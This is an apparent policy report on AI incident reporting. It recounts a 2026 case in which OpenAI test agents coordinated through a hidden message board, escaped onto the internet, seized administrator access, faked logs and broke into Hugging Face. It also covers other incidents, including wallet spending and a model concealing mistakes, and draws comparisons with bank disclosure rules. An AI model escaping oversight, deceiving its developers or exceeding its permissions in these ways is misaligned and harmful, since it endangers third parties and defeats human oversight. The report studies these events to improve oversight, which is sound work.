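Hugging Face, the victim of the July 2026 attack, was the first to disclose it publicly. On 16 July, it announced that an AI agent, a model that works through many steps by itself, had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own. By then, some OpenAI staff had known for about eight weeks that agents in the company's tests were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission.

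If an incident report describes an early warning sign, someone may stop the activity before it hurts anyone. If the report comes too late for that, other developers can still check whether they have the same problem.

### What the two companies knew, and when

OpenAI tests its models on isolated computers, and agents working on separate tasks are not supposed to communicate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent used an internal software service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the internet access at about that time.

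A technical report that OpenAI published alongside this account describes two more warnings. On 27 June, on-call staff traced a monitoring alert to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. They saw that the agents were using the software service as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' access, then restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board.

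Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems in search of test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, advised users to replace their access tokens and said the company had told law enforcement. At that point, the company did not know which model was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating after an alert about agents attacking its systems. The next day, the two companies compared their findings and discovered that they were examining the same stolen credentials.

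In its notice of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" but did not mention the warnings of May and June. A week later it added that the more capable of the two models was a research prototype it had never planned to release, and that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. State officials knew about some of the warnings by 10 August, when Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that OpenAI had detected similar behavior in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI published the dates of the warnings on 26 August and conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

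Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators OpenAI let in agreed not to examine how well the company had responded, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. California's lawsuit over the attack, filed in November, may produce a more independent account.

### Whether it was a critical safety incident

Three state laws require reports of critical safety incidents, but only California's was in force in July. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written for the legal research group LawAI, applies that law's four categories to the attack and concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

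Tampering with or stealing model weights counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt, so the attack does not meet this criterion, whatever the agents took.

To count as harm from a catastrophic risk, an incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, which is far below that threshold.

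Most people would describe what happened as loss of control of a model, since the agents left their test environment and attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test. But the loss-of-control category also requires a death or an injury.

That leaves deception, which requires no harm but has three conditions. The first is that the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that this was arguable, because the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody had reported whether they tried to hide what they were doing. The case is stronger now because, according to Mission Local, the outside investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

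Second, the deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking skills, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company, so the event probably meets this condition.

Third, the event must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the damage was small and far from mass injury. The state could have argued that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and that OpenAI itself called the event a "warning shot". But the law counts such an attack only if it could contribute to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a break-in to steal test answers is weak evidence of that risk.

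A developer therefore has to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has risen before it knows if it must report an incident. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need incident reports to help answer such questions.

The Office of Emergency Services did not think the event qualified. When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked at the August hearing whether any reports had come in through the state's portal, Snow said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI had not met the threshold, according to CalMatters' transcript. He did not say which part of the definition the event failed to meet. When Bauer-Kahan listed the thresholds, she mentioned deaths, injuries and $1 billion in damage, but not deception, the one category that might have applied. The background paper for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial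 Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also left deception out of its summary of the law.

A spokesperson for the office later defended the law to Mission Local, arguing that it was not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That limit is sensible, because the state would learn nothing about AI from a report that a criminal had tricked an employee into giving up a password. But in July the model was the attacker, and an office trying to understand the risks of frontier models would presumably want to know about that. Snow told the hearing that the office was still evaluating the thresholds.

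### How banks recognized losses late

In three of the four categories, a developer doesn't have to report until someone has been hurt or enormous damage has occurred. Bank accounting once had a similar rule, called the incurred-loss rule. A bank recorded a loss on a loan only when a past event, such as a missed payment, made the loss probable. It could not record losses it merely expected, however confident it was. The rule was meant to stop managers from recording imaginary losses in good years and reversing them in bad years to make profits look steady.

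Suppose a bank has $80 million of capital and $1 billion of loans to builders, all with a risk weight of 100%, so its capital ratio is 8%. In January the property market collapses, and the bank's staff expect to lose $40 million on these loans over the next two years. Under the old incurred-loss rule, the bank keeps reporting 8% because every borrower is still paying. Expected-loss rules replaced that rule from 2018 in international standards and from 2020 for large US banks. Under them, the bank records the $40 million loss at once, which leaves $40 million of capital against $960 million of loans, a ratio of 4.2%. Bondholders then find out in January, before any builders default, when they can still demand a higher yield or refuse to lend.

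The old rule left room for judgment, and some banks recognized losses sooner than others. Bushman and Williams (2015), in *Delayed Expected Loss Recognition and the Risk Profile of Banks*, used this variation to study the effects of delay. They measured how well changes in bad loans in the current and following quarter explained the provisions US banks set aside for loan losses, beyond what past changes explained. Prompt banks set money aside for loans that are about to go bad, while slow banks mostly react to loans that have already gone bad.

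In recessions, the slow banks were more likely to suffer severe falls in their share prices, especially if they had little capital. Their troubles also tended to coincide with those of the banking sector as a whole. Bushman and Williams suggest that unrecorded losses build up until a recession, when the bank has to admit them just as new capital is hardest to raise, and that investors are wary of a bank whose accounts they can't trust. The study shows an association, so it is possible that badly run banks both recognize losses late and take more risk. (Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, was a different case, because it had already published the losses that frightened its depositors.)

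In the message board case of May and June, OpenAI had evidence that something was wrong, but no one had been harmed. A bank is in a similar position when a builder it has lent to is in trouble but has not yet missed a payment. Late reporting may be a bigger problem in AI than it was in banking, because a bad loan eventually shows up in a bank's accounts, while a near miss that does no damage may never become public.

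### What developers disclosed voluntarily

Snow told the hearing that the state knew about the summer's incidents through voluntary disclosure, not a legal reporting requirement. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' own accounts would probably be more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

OpenAI's notice also led a competitor to check for the same problem. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that her company responded by reviewing about 141,000 of its test logs. It found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations after a misconfigured test environment left them connected to the internet. Anthropic published these cases on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's notice, and paused tests with open internet access. Meta disclosed a similar incident around the same time. Google later confirmed one, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini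 hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Anthropic's review is good evidence that publication can improve safety. Anthropic had missed three break-ins by its own models, found them because a competitor had published, and changed how it ran its tests. A confidential report to the Office of Emergency Services would probably not have had the same effect, at least not within nine days.

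OpenAI's disclosures were less systematic. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that on 20 July, the day before its notice about Hugging Face, OpenAI described a separate case in which it paused a model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. But in early September, Reuters tied the company to a May incident it had not disclosed, in which its agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI then promised a regular procedure for disclosures. It admitted that its earlier ones had been "ad hoc", according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

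*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's new scheme for disclosing misalignment, meaning cases where a model has acted against its developer's intentions. Any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve other companies generally take longer, though OpenAI may publish an initial notice first. An employee who wants to publish a case and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. The scheme is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which cases qualify.

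The first six reports came out on 16 September 2026. In one, a model in training wrote notes telling its future self to conceal mistakes. The earliest incident dated from October 2025, so it took about eleven months to become public. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI added four incidents from June in October, three of which it had not known about until August or September. In one of these, on 26 June, a model spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to complete a task. OpenAI discovered this in September and disclosed it in mid-October, more than three months after it happened.

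By then, OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on its disclosure page, most of them from May or June. The most recent happened on 6 October and was public by 16 October.

The long delays therefore seem to have happened mostly because OpenAI didn't know what its models had done. OpenAI says it now monitors all of its reinforcement-learning and testing traffic for misalignment, which may explain why the October incident came out so quickly. A legal deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would not have shortened the delay in the wallet case much, because nobody discovered that incident until September.

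A long list of incidents can also make a company that searches for them carefully seem less safe than one that doesn't search. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. OpenAI's 19 reports don't show whether its models misbehave more often than those of a competitor that has published none.

### Reporting near misses

Arnold and Llerena would make developers report events likely to change what officials or the public believe about the risks, whether or not anyone was harmed. These could be unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or failures of safety and security. Before the attack, OpenAI's staff found at least three things that might have counted. The table shows when OpenAI would have had to report each one under New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline, if those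 laws had covered it.

| What OpenAI staff found | When | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Alert traced to the hacking test | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Agents in control of the software service | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| Link to the attack on Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

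The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Under a 15-day deadline, only the first finding would have been reported in time, compared with the first three under a 72-hour deadline. OpenAI voluntarily gave notice of the attack itself before either deadline.

An early report might still have changed nothing, because in California it would have gone to a state office in confidence and Hugging Face would not have seen it. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn companies at risk, and caution that reports are of little use if they stay inside an agency with limited authority. The duty to report might have helped more inside OpenAI, where the staff who found the message board on 27 June did not think it serious enough to stop the test. A legal deadline might have forced them to ask someone senior.

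The main drawback is the number of reports. Models often misbehave in tests. Arnold and Llerena note that the evaluator METR has found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If developers had to report every attempt, officials would have trouble finding the few that matter. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring only brief reports on this wider class of events and fuller ones on the most serious. They also suggest letting developers send a simple notice first and the details after the emergency.

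Like compulsory publication of test results, a rule requiring developers to report near misses gives them a reason not to look for problems, because a company that monitors its agents closely will have more to report than one that doesn't. To counter this, Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum standards for the assessments that trigger reports and letting companies report anonymously and in aggregate. Anonymity would make developers more willing to search for problems, but it would prevent customers and investors from learning which developer had them.

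### Covering models that are not for sale

The model that did most of the damage in July was one that OpenAI never meant to release, so SB 53 did not require a transparency report on it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of questions that developers should answer about the models they use internally. They would put general answers in a public report and send sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They give priority to four questions:

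- Which worrying behaviors does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review?

The first question bears directly on what went wrong in June. OpenAI had an incident response plan, but it began adding rules for when staff must escalate misaligned behavior and who may decide to stop a test only after the attack. If OpenAI had been required in the spring to describe its planned responses, someone inside or outside the company might have noticed that these rules were missing. From the answers to the second and third questions, outsiders would have learned that OpenAI was running a highly capable model under reduced safeguards.

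However, the proposal might not have covered OpenAI's prototype, which was being tested when it attacked Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one that does sensitive work for its developer, such as AI research or testing other models. To cover incidents like this one, a law based on their definition would also have to include models that are being tested.

Disclosure about internal models does developers more commercial harm than disclosure about models already on sale. Competitors could learn what a developer is working on long before release and might speed up their own research. Details of the safeguards could also help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them. Charnock and colleagues think summaries and confidential reports can address most of these problems. They also acknowledge that a developer that must publish unflattering findings about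 its own practices may choose not to examine those practices too closely, and that a regulator without access to the models may be unable to verify what it is told.

### Regular reports

Developers publish system cards when they release a model, so outsiders can't use them to learn about the risks of a model that is still in training or will never be released. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on internal models every 90 days, or sooner if the models' use changes significantly.

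Whether a quarterly report would have arrived before the July attack depends on when it was due. The agents first accessed the internet on 26 May, and the attack began 46 days later, on 11 July. If a report is due every 90 days and the due date is equally likely to be any day in the cycle, the chance that one was due within those 46 days is 46/90, or 51%. For the 14 days between the alert of 27 June and the attack, the chance is 14/90, or 16%. A report triggered by a significant change could have come sooner, but only if OpenAI had recognized the change as significant, which it failed to do.

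OpenAI may have mentioned the message board in one of the confidential summaries that SB 53 already requires, but the public can't tell. Those summaries cover only catastrophic risk, so a developer that did not consider the message board relevant to that risk had no obvious reason to include it.

Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of regular reports to come from setting up the process, since developers can reuse their system cards and confidential summaries. A fixed schedule also gives developers less reason to avoid looking for incidents, because they have to report whether or not they find any. It also removes the pressure to finish an assessment before a release date, an advantage that Arnold and Llerena credit to METR. But a developer that has not monitored its models can still truthfully report that it knows of no incidents.

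### OpenAI's request to widen SB 53

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for compulsory disclosure of attacks by AI agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, which it had supported only after Newsom signed it.

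OpenAI wants developers to be required to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information. This definition would clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It might not have covered the message board inside OpenAI's own systems, or the events of 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Both were signs of the same problem, but they broke only OpenAI's security.

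The duty to monitor is the most useful part of the request because it would apply before a developer has found anything. A company could no longer avoid reporting incidents by not monitoring its agents, although the law would have to define how much monitoring is enough. Monitoring would also be expensive. OpenAI's John Lindsay told the August hearing that a single investigation of the July attack involved going through billions of agent actions. OpenAI already does much of this monitoring, so a legal duty would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that has not started.

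Nathan Calvin of Encode, who has criticized OpenAI's conduct over SB 53, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers. The request came in the last days of California's legislative session. Lawmakers were still asking for more safeguards when they questioned AI executives at another hearing in late October, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026).

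## Whether outsiders understand what is published

Outsiders can't use a report to discipline a company if they don't understand it, even if it is accurate and timely. *Pillar 3 disclosures*, a Bank of England review (Calver and Owladi, 2017), separates disclosure from transparency for this reason. A company discloses by publishing information, but it is transparent only if the information is reliable and readers can interpret and use it.

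Bank investors ought to understand disclosures better than readers of AI safety documents do. They study accounts for a living, lose money when they misread them, and work with fairly settled accounting rules. If they struggled to understand banks, AI developers will probably be even harder for customers and journalists to understand.

### Whether professional investors could read banks

The economist Donald Morgan tested whether outsiders find banks harder to judge than other companies in *Rating Banks* (2002), which measured how often the rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's disagreed about new bonds. Two competent agencies should usually agree about a company whose risks are easy to see. Morgan found that they disagreed more often about banks and insurers than about other companies. He linked the disagreement to banks' loans and trading assets, whose risks are hard to observe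 or easy to change, and found that banks' high leverage made it worse.

Mark Flannery, Simon Kwan and Mahendrakumar Nimalendran looked for the same problem in the stock market. A share dealer loses money to people who know more about the company than he does, so he protects himself by widening the gap between his buying and selling prices. If banks were unusually hard to value, the gap should be wider for their shares. In a 2004 study, they found large US banks' shares traded much like those of similar-sized companies outside finance. Smaller banks' shares traded less often, but with similar gaps.

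They returned to the question in 2013 with data from 1993 to 2009, which included two crises. In normal times they again found only limited evidence that banks were unusually opaque. But during the crises, the cost of trading with better-informed people rose more for bank shares than for other shares.

These results are compatible with Morgan's. In a calm year, a share trader mostly needs to estimate a bank's profits, while a rating agency has to judge how likely the bank is to fail. Readers of AI safety documents have a task like the agency's, because they must judge the chance of a rare disaster.

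According to Calver and Owladi, investors before the 2007–2008 crisis could not tell risky banks from safe ones and lent to both on similar terms. When investors became frightened, they still could not tell the banks apart, so healthy banks also had to pay more to borrow.

### What banks put in their reports

Some of the difficulty came from the documents. Early Pillar 3 reports had no common format, which Calver and Owladi say made it easier for banks to obfuscate. In 2012 a task force of banks, investors, analysts and auditors complained that the volume of disjointed disclosures hid the relevant facts, and that much of the language was vague or legalistic. The task force made 32 recommendations, and the banks graded themselves on how well they followed them. In 2015 a group of users checked the grades and found that the banks had done less than they reported.

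Regulators responded with common templates and more requirements. The Pillar 3 reports of the six largest UK lenders grew steadily longer between 2008 and 2016, and their lengths still varied greatly between banks.

The European Banking Authority, the EU agency that coordinates national bank supervisors, then examined how 12 systemically important banks had used the common formats in their reports for 2018. EBA (2020) found that the formats had made the reports more consistent, but that banks still left out information without giving a reason, structured their reports differently and calculated changes over time inconsistently. Readers sometimes had trouble finding the reports. A trade-press article on the assessment, *The open data revolution in banking falls short*, adds that some banks left compulsory templates entirely blank or put the report in a hard-to-find part of their website.

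Supervisors don't always check banks' disclosures. The EBA's *Peer review on Pillar 3 disclosures* (2026) rated six supervisors on four benchmarks. Most did well, but Sweden's scored "not applied" on three of the four because it had no specific process for regularly assessing compliance. It did not consider poor Pillar 3 reports a significant risk to financial stability and spent its resources elsewhere. Swedish law does, however, require banks to put detailed capital figures in their audited accounts. More than twenty years after the Basel Committee adopted Pillar 3, banks' reports have become much easier to compare, but only because regulators kept revising the format.

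### The dog and the frisbee

Even a complete report may contain the wrong numbers. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech by two Bank of England officials, argues that simple measures often work better than complicated ones when the future is uncertain. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing physics by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant. Bank regulation, however, had become more complicated. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, was 30 pages long and had five risk weights. Basel II was 347 pages long, and a large bank's models under it could contain several million parameters, often estimated from only a few years or decades of data.

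Haldane and Madouros compared the risk-weighted capital ratio with the leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital by its total assets and treats all assets alike. The leverage ratio is roughly the inverse of the figure Lehman reported, so a higher ratio is safer. The bank in the earlier example had $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of loans, and raised its risk-weighted ratio from 8% to 11.4% by adjusting a model. Its leverage ratio would have stayed at 4%.

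They then checked which ratio, measured before the crisis, was better at identifying the banks that later failed or needed a government rescue.

| | Large global banks | US banks, mostly small |
|---|---|---|
| **Banks in the sample** | About 100 | About 8,500 |
| **Failures** | 37 | 442 |
| **Risk-weighted ratio** | No significant difference between failed and surviving banks | Predicted failure |
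| **Leverage ratio** | On average 1.2 percentage points lower at the failed banks | Did not significantly predict failure |

For the large banks, which had the most complex models, investors would have done better to ignore the risk weights. Dividing the market value of a bank's shares by its total assets worked better still, with about ten times the explanatory power of the risk-weighted ratio.

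The result was reversed for small banks, and Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. Risk weights may work better for simple banks, whose risks are easier to measure. Alternatively, US banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets because the ratio doesn't account for risk. If so, a simple measure becomes less informative once companies have to satisfy it.

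Another of their tests suggests that collecting more facts about a company may not help outsiders understand it better. They built a model from five indicators that supervisors commonly use: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. When they fitted it to a random sample of 100 small US banks and used it to predict failures among the others, it did worse than any one of the indicators alone, and worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With a sample of 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a single measure of liquidity.

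Later work supports the main finding. Aikman and colleagues found that simple indicators often outperformed complex ones in predicting which large banks failed in the crisis. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones.

AI has no equivalent of the leverage ratio, a single crude figure that outsiders could use to compare developers. Haldane and Madouros could tell which ratio was better only because 37 of the large banks in their sample had failed, and AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. Researchers could try the same test on smaller failures, such as escapes from test environments, if developers reported those consistently.

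### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's investors and depositors had a clear and accurate number, but most of them did nothing about it for months. The bank served technology start-ups in California. Its deposits roughly tripled in 2020 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-dated bonds when interest rates were very low. Those bonds lost value when rates rose in 2022. For example, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about $80 per $100 of face value if new bonds pay 4%.

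Accounting rules let a bank record a bond at cost if the bank intends to hold it to maturity. Silicon Valley Bank's accounts for the end of 2022 listed $91.3 billion of these bonds and gave their market value, $76.2 billion, in brackets on the same line of the balance sheet. The gap of about $15 billion was almost as large as the bank's $16 billion of equity. In November, the bank had published a slightly larger gap for September. Its main capital ratio was still about 12%, because the capital rules left these losses out.

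Anyone could have found the problem by subtracting one number from another. At least one investor did. William Martin, a short seller, wrote about it publicly in January 2023. The bank's share price had fallen by about two thirds in 2022, although many technology-related shares also fell that year. Depositors had the strongest reason to worry, because 94% of deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. Deposits shrank in 2022, but largely because start-ups were spending their cash.

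On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise new capital. The next day, depositors withdrew about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of all deposits. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, and officials closed it that morning.

The depositors may have been inattentive, or they may have had good reason to wait. The bonds would have paid out in full if the bank could hold them to maturity, so a depositor who understood the losses in November was safe as long as the others stayed. After the announcement in March, every depositor knew that the others were looking at the same figure. In either case, the published figure put little pressure on the managers while they could still have raised capital calmly, and when the pressure came in March, it destroyed the bank in two days.

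Outsiders can likewise fail to use an alarming fact in a system card. The public dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about OpenAI's internal safeguards, although the system card also showed how quickly the UK AI Security Institute had found a way past the safeguards against misuse.

### Comparing system cards

Bank investors could at least compare one bank's ratio with another's, but system cards differ even in length. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six pages when it appeared in April 2025, though Google published more in a technical report two months later. Anthropic's May card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had about 120 pages, and OpenAI's August card for GPT-5 had about 60. A longer card gives readers much more to check, though it isn't necessarily better.

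The three companies also described danger on different scales. OpenAI used "High" and "Critical" levels, Google DeepMind used "critical capability levels", and Anthropic used "AI Safety Levels". A reader can't tell whether a model that falls below one company's threshold would also fall below another's.

Even results from the same test may not be comparable. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a hacking puzzle on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A developer that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 40%. A developer that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report 1 − 0.6^10, or about 99%. Unless both cards state the number of attempts, the same model can look fairly harmless in one and dangerous in the other.

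The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares developers by checking what each discloses against 100 indicators and giving it a score out of 100. In the 2025 edition, by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, the average across 13 companies was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. The indicators and the companies had both changed, so part of the fall may not reflect a change in behavior. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and what happens after release.

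The index is useful for seeing what each company publishes, but it doesn't rank companies by safety. IBM, which does not build the most capable models, came first by a wide margin, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all placed in the middle. A developer can score a point by disclosing a worrying fact, so a customer who treated the total as a safety grade would misread it.

### Anthropic's prospectus

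A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must publish a prospectus that describes the risks to investors. Anthropic's, which became public in October 2026, has 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. At 250 words a minute, Anthropic's risk factors would take over four and a half hours to read and Meta's about an hour. The length is weak evidence of how dangerous the company is, because the risk factors of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, run to 50,400 words.

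Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI and says that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. These statements appear alongside routine warnings about supply contracts and debt in a section more than 90 pages long.

Three careful readers of Anthropic's S-1 filing came to quite different conclusions within a week. Mills called it an unusually candid warning. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that Anthropic was playing down the danger "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound like a normal company. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objected that the filing covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but not to everyone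 else. He compared it with his own register of 103 AI risks and found that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills.

Readers disagreed about Anthropic's prospectus partly because they judged it by different standards. It is startling next to other companies' prospectuses but may seem mild next to what some people at AI companies have said about extinction. There is no agreed measure of the risk, so readers have to supply their own standard, and their verdict depends heavily on which one they use. The document also keeps changing. By 17 November Anthropic had filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so anyone who had worked through the October version had to find out what was different.

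### A simulated market for AI systems

An experiment suggests that ordinary people can do quite well with incomplete information if it is simple enough. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 online participants make 30 decisions each, judging whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins for each correct answer.

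Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score. The score was high for every good system but also for a third of the bad ones, much as a real model can do well on a benchmark and badly in use. A final group also saw the quality of each system's training data, which perfectly distinguished the good systems from the bad ones.

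The chance that a system with a high score is good is

Pr(good | high score) = (1 − λ) / ((1 − λ) + λβ)

where λ is the share of bad systems in the market and β is the share of bad systems that have a high score, here one third. If six systems in ten are bad, the chance is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3), or 67%. Choosing a high-scoring system then earns an average of 0.67 × 27 + 0.33 × 4.5 = 19.5 coins per decision. Choosing at random earns 13.5, and Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to earn about 16.5. The score therefore turns a bad bet into a good one.

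| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a high-scoring system is good | Extra coins per ten decisions from seeing scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 36 |
| 6 | 67% | 24 |
| 9 | 25% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

Participants who saw the scores did not use AI more often, but they avoided more of the bad systems. This benefit made up for a doubling of bad systems from three to six. When nine were bad, the scores helped little, because most of the high-scoring systems were bad too.

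Participants with full information did not make ideal choices either. Erlei and colleagues tested full information only in the market with nine bad systems, where participants could identify the one good system with certainty. Participants delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to that system and lost an average of 147 coins by making the rest themselves.

This result is encouraging for disclosure, but the participants had advantages that buyers of real AI systems lack. They were choosing for their own benefit, the scores were truthful and all on one scale, and they learned after each decision whether the answer had been right. A company reading about the risk of an engineered pandemic gets several incompatible scores from the developers themselves, and no feedback unless something terrible happens. The result applies better to everyday reliability, such as how often a model makes mistakes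 in legal research, than to catastrophic risk.

### Leaving it to experts

Supporters of disclosure can reply that only a few people need to understand the documents, as long as everyone else can follow their conclusions. Banking already works partly this way. According to the trade-press article on Pillar 3, its publisher has used the data in hundreds of its own articles, and analysts commonly ask bank executives why their risk-weighted assets or capital have changed. In AI, the Midas Project spotted the possible conflict between OpenAI's framework and its system card. Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on system cards, published one on Anthropic's prospectus two days after Mills's article. He describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate, but says the important parts still matter.

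Experts are very good at finding contradictions of this sort, where both statements are published. They are less useful when the answer depends on evidence the developer has withheld, which is why outsiders could not settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. Readers also have to decide which expert to believe. Someone who read only Mills would have had a different idea of how frank Anthropic had been than someone who read only Mowshowitz. And at Silicon Valley Bank, even an informed reader's correct public warning did not start a general withdrawal or make the bank raise capital.

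Outside checks may help people trust what they read. Calver and Owladi cite research showing that investors use information in annual reports more when they believe someone has audited it, and suggest extending audits to Pillar 3. An expert commentator can't offer that assurance without seeing the records behind the document.

AI tools can take over much of the reading. The British banking lobby group UK Finance (2026) argues against new formatting rules on the grounds that AI is quickly getting better at extracting data from ordinary documents. That is a good argument where the problem is volume. A model can go through a 120-page system card in moments, list every test in it and flag each promise that has changed since the last version. So length alone is a much weaker obstacle than it was when Ben-Shahar and Schneider wrote about disclosure in 2010.

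But an AI tool can't supply the information missing from a blank Pillar 3 template, or convert one developer's hacking score into another's if the two ran different tests. Many of the best tools also come from the companies under examination, which creates a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz, for example, links to charts that Claude, Anthropic's own model, made from the prospectus data. There is no sign that the charts were wrong, but a reader who wants an independent judgment of Anthropic's safety should probably ask more than one company's model.

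### Standard templates and machine-readable files

Bank regulators are still working on the format of banks' disclosures. Most banks publish their Pillar 3 data only as PDFs, which makes the figures difficult to collect and compare, according to the Basel Committee's *Machine-readable Pillar 3 disclosure* (2025). The committee proposed a standard machine-readable format and asked for comments by 5 March 2026. It would take effect on 1 January 2029, almost 25 years after the committee published Basel II.

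Europe has moved sooner, and large banks there began sending their reports to a central EU website on 26 January 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *New digital tool allows comparison of prudential data across EU banks* (2026). Readers no longer have to search each bank's site. EBA (2026) describes fixed templates for figures and more flexible tables for explanations, which let banks describe their particular circumstances without changing how they report the numbers.

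UK Finance thinks the Basel proposal would cost more than it is worth, because its members see little demand for Pillar 3 reports and users mainly want a few of the templates in machine-readable form. It also thinks AI tools will very probably overtake the proposal before it starts in 2029. Its members would pay for the change, so they have a reason to doubt its value. But if few people read the reports now, a better file format may not attract many more. GFMA and two other financial trade associations jointly supported the aim and a phased introduction, but warned that regulators and banks often interpret reporting rules differently, which adds cost and makes the data less uniform.

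That warning matters more for AI than the file format does, because even machine-readable summaries like those Illinois will require are hard to compare if developers describe their tests differently. A useful template would have to standardize how developers describe each result. It could include the name and version of the test, the number of attempts, whether the safeguards were on, how many tasks the developer skipped, and the score the developer had decided in advance to treat as dangerous. If the GPT-5.3-Codex card had included that score, readers could have checked OpenAI's rating against it.

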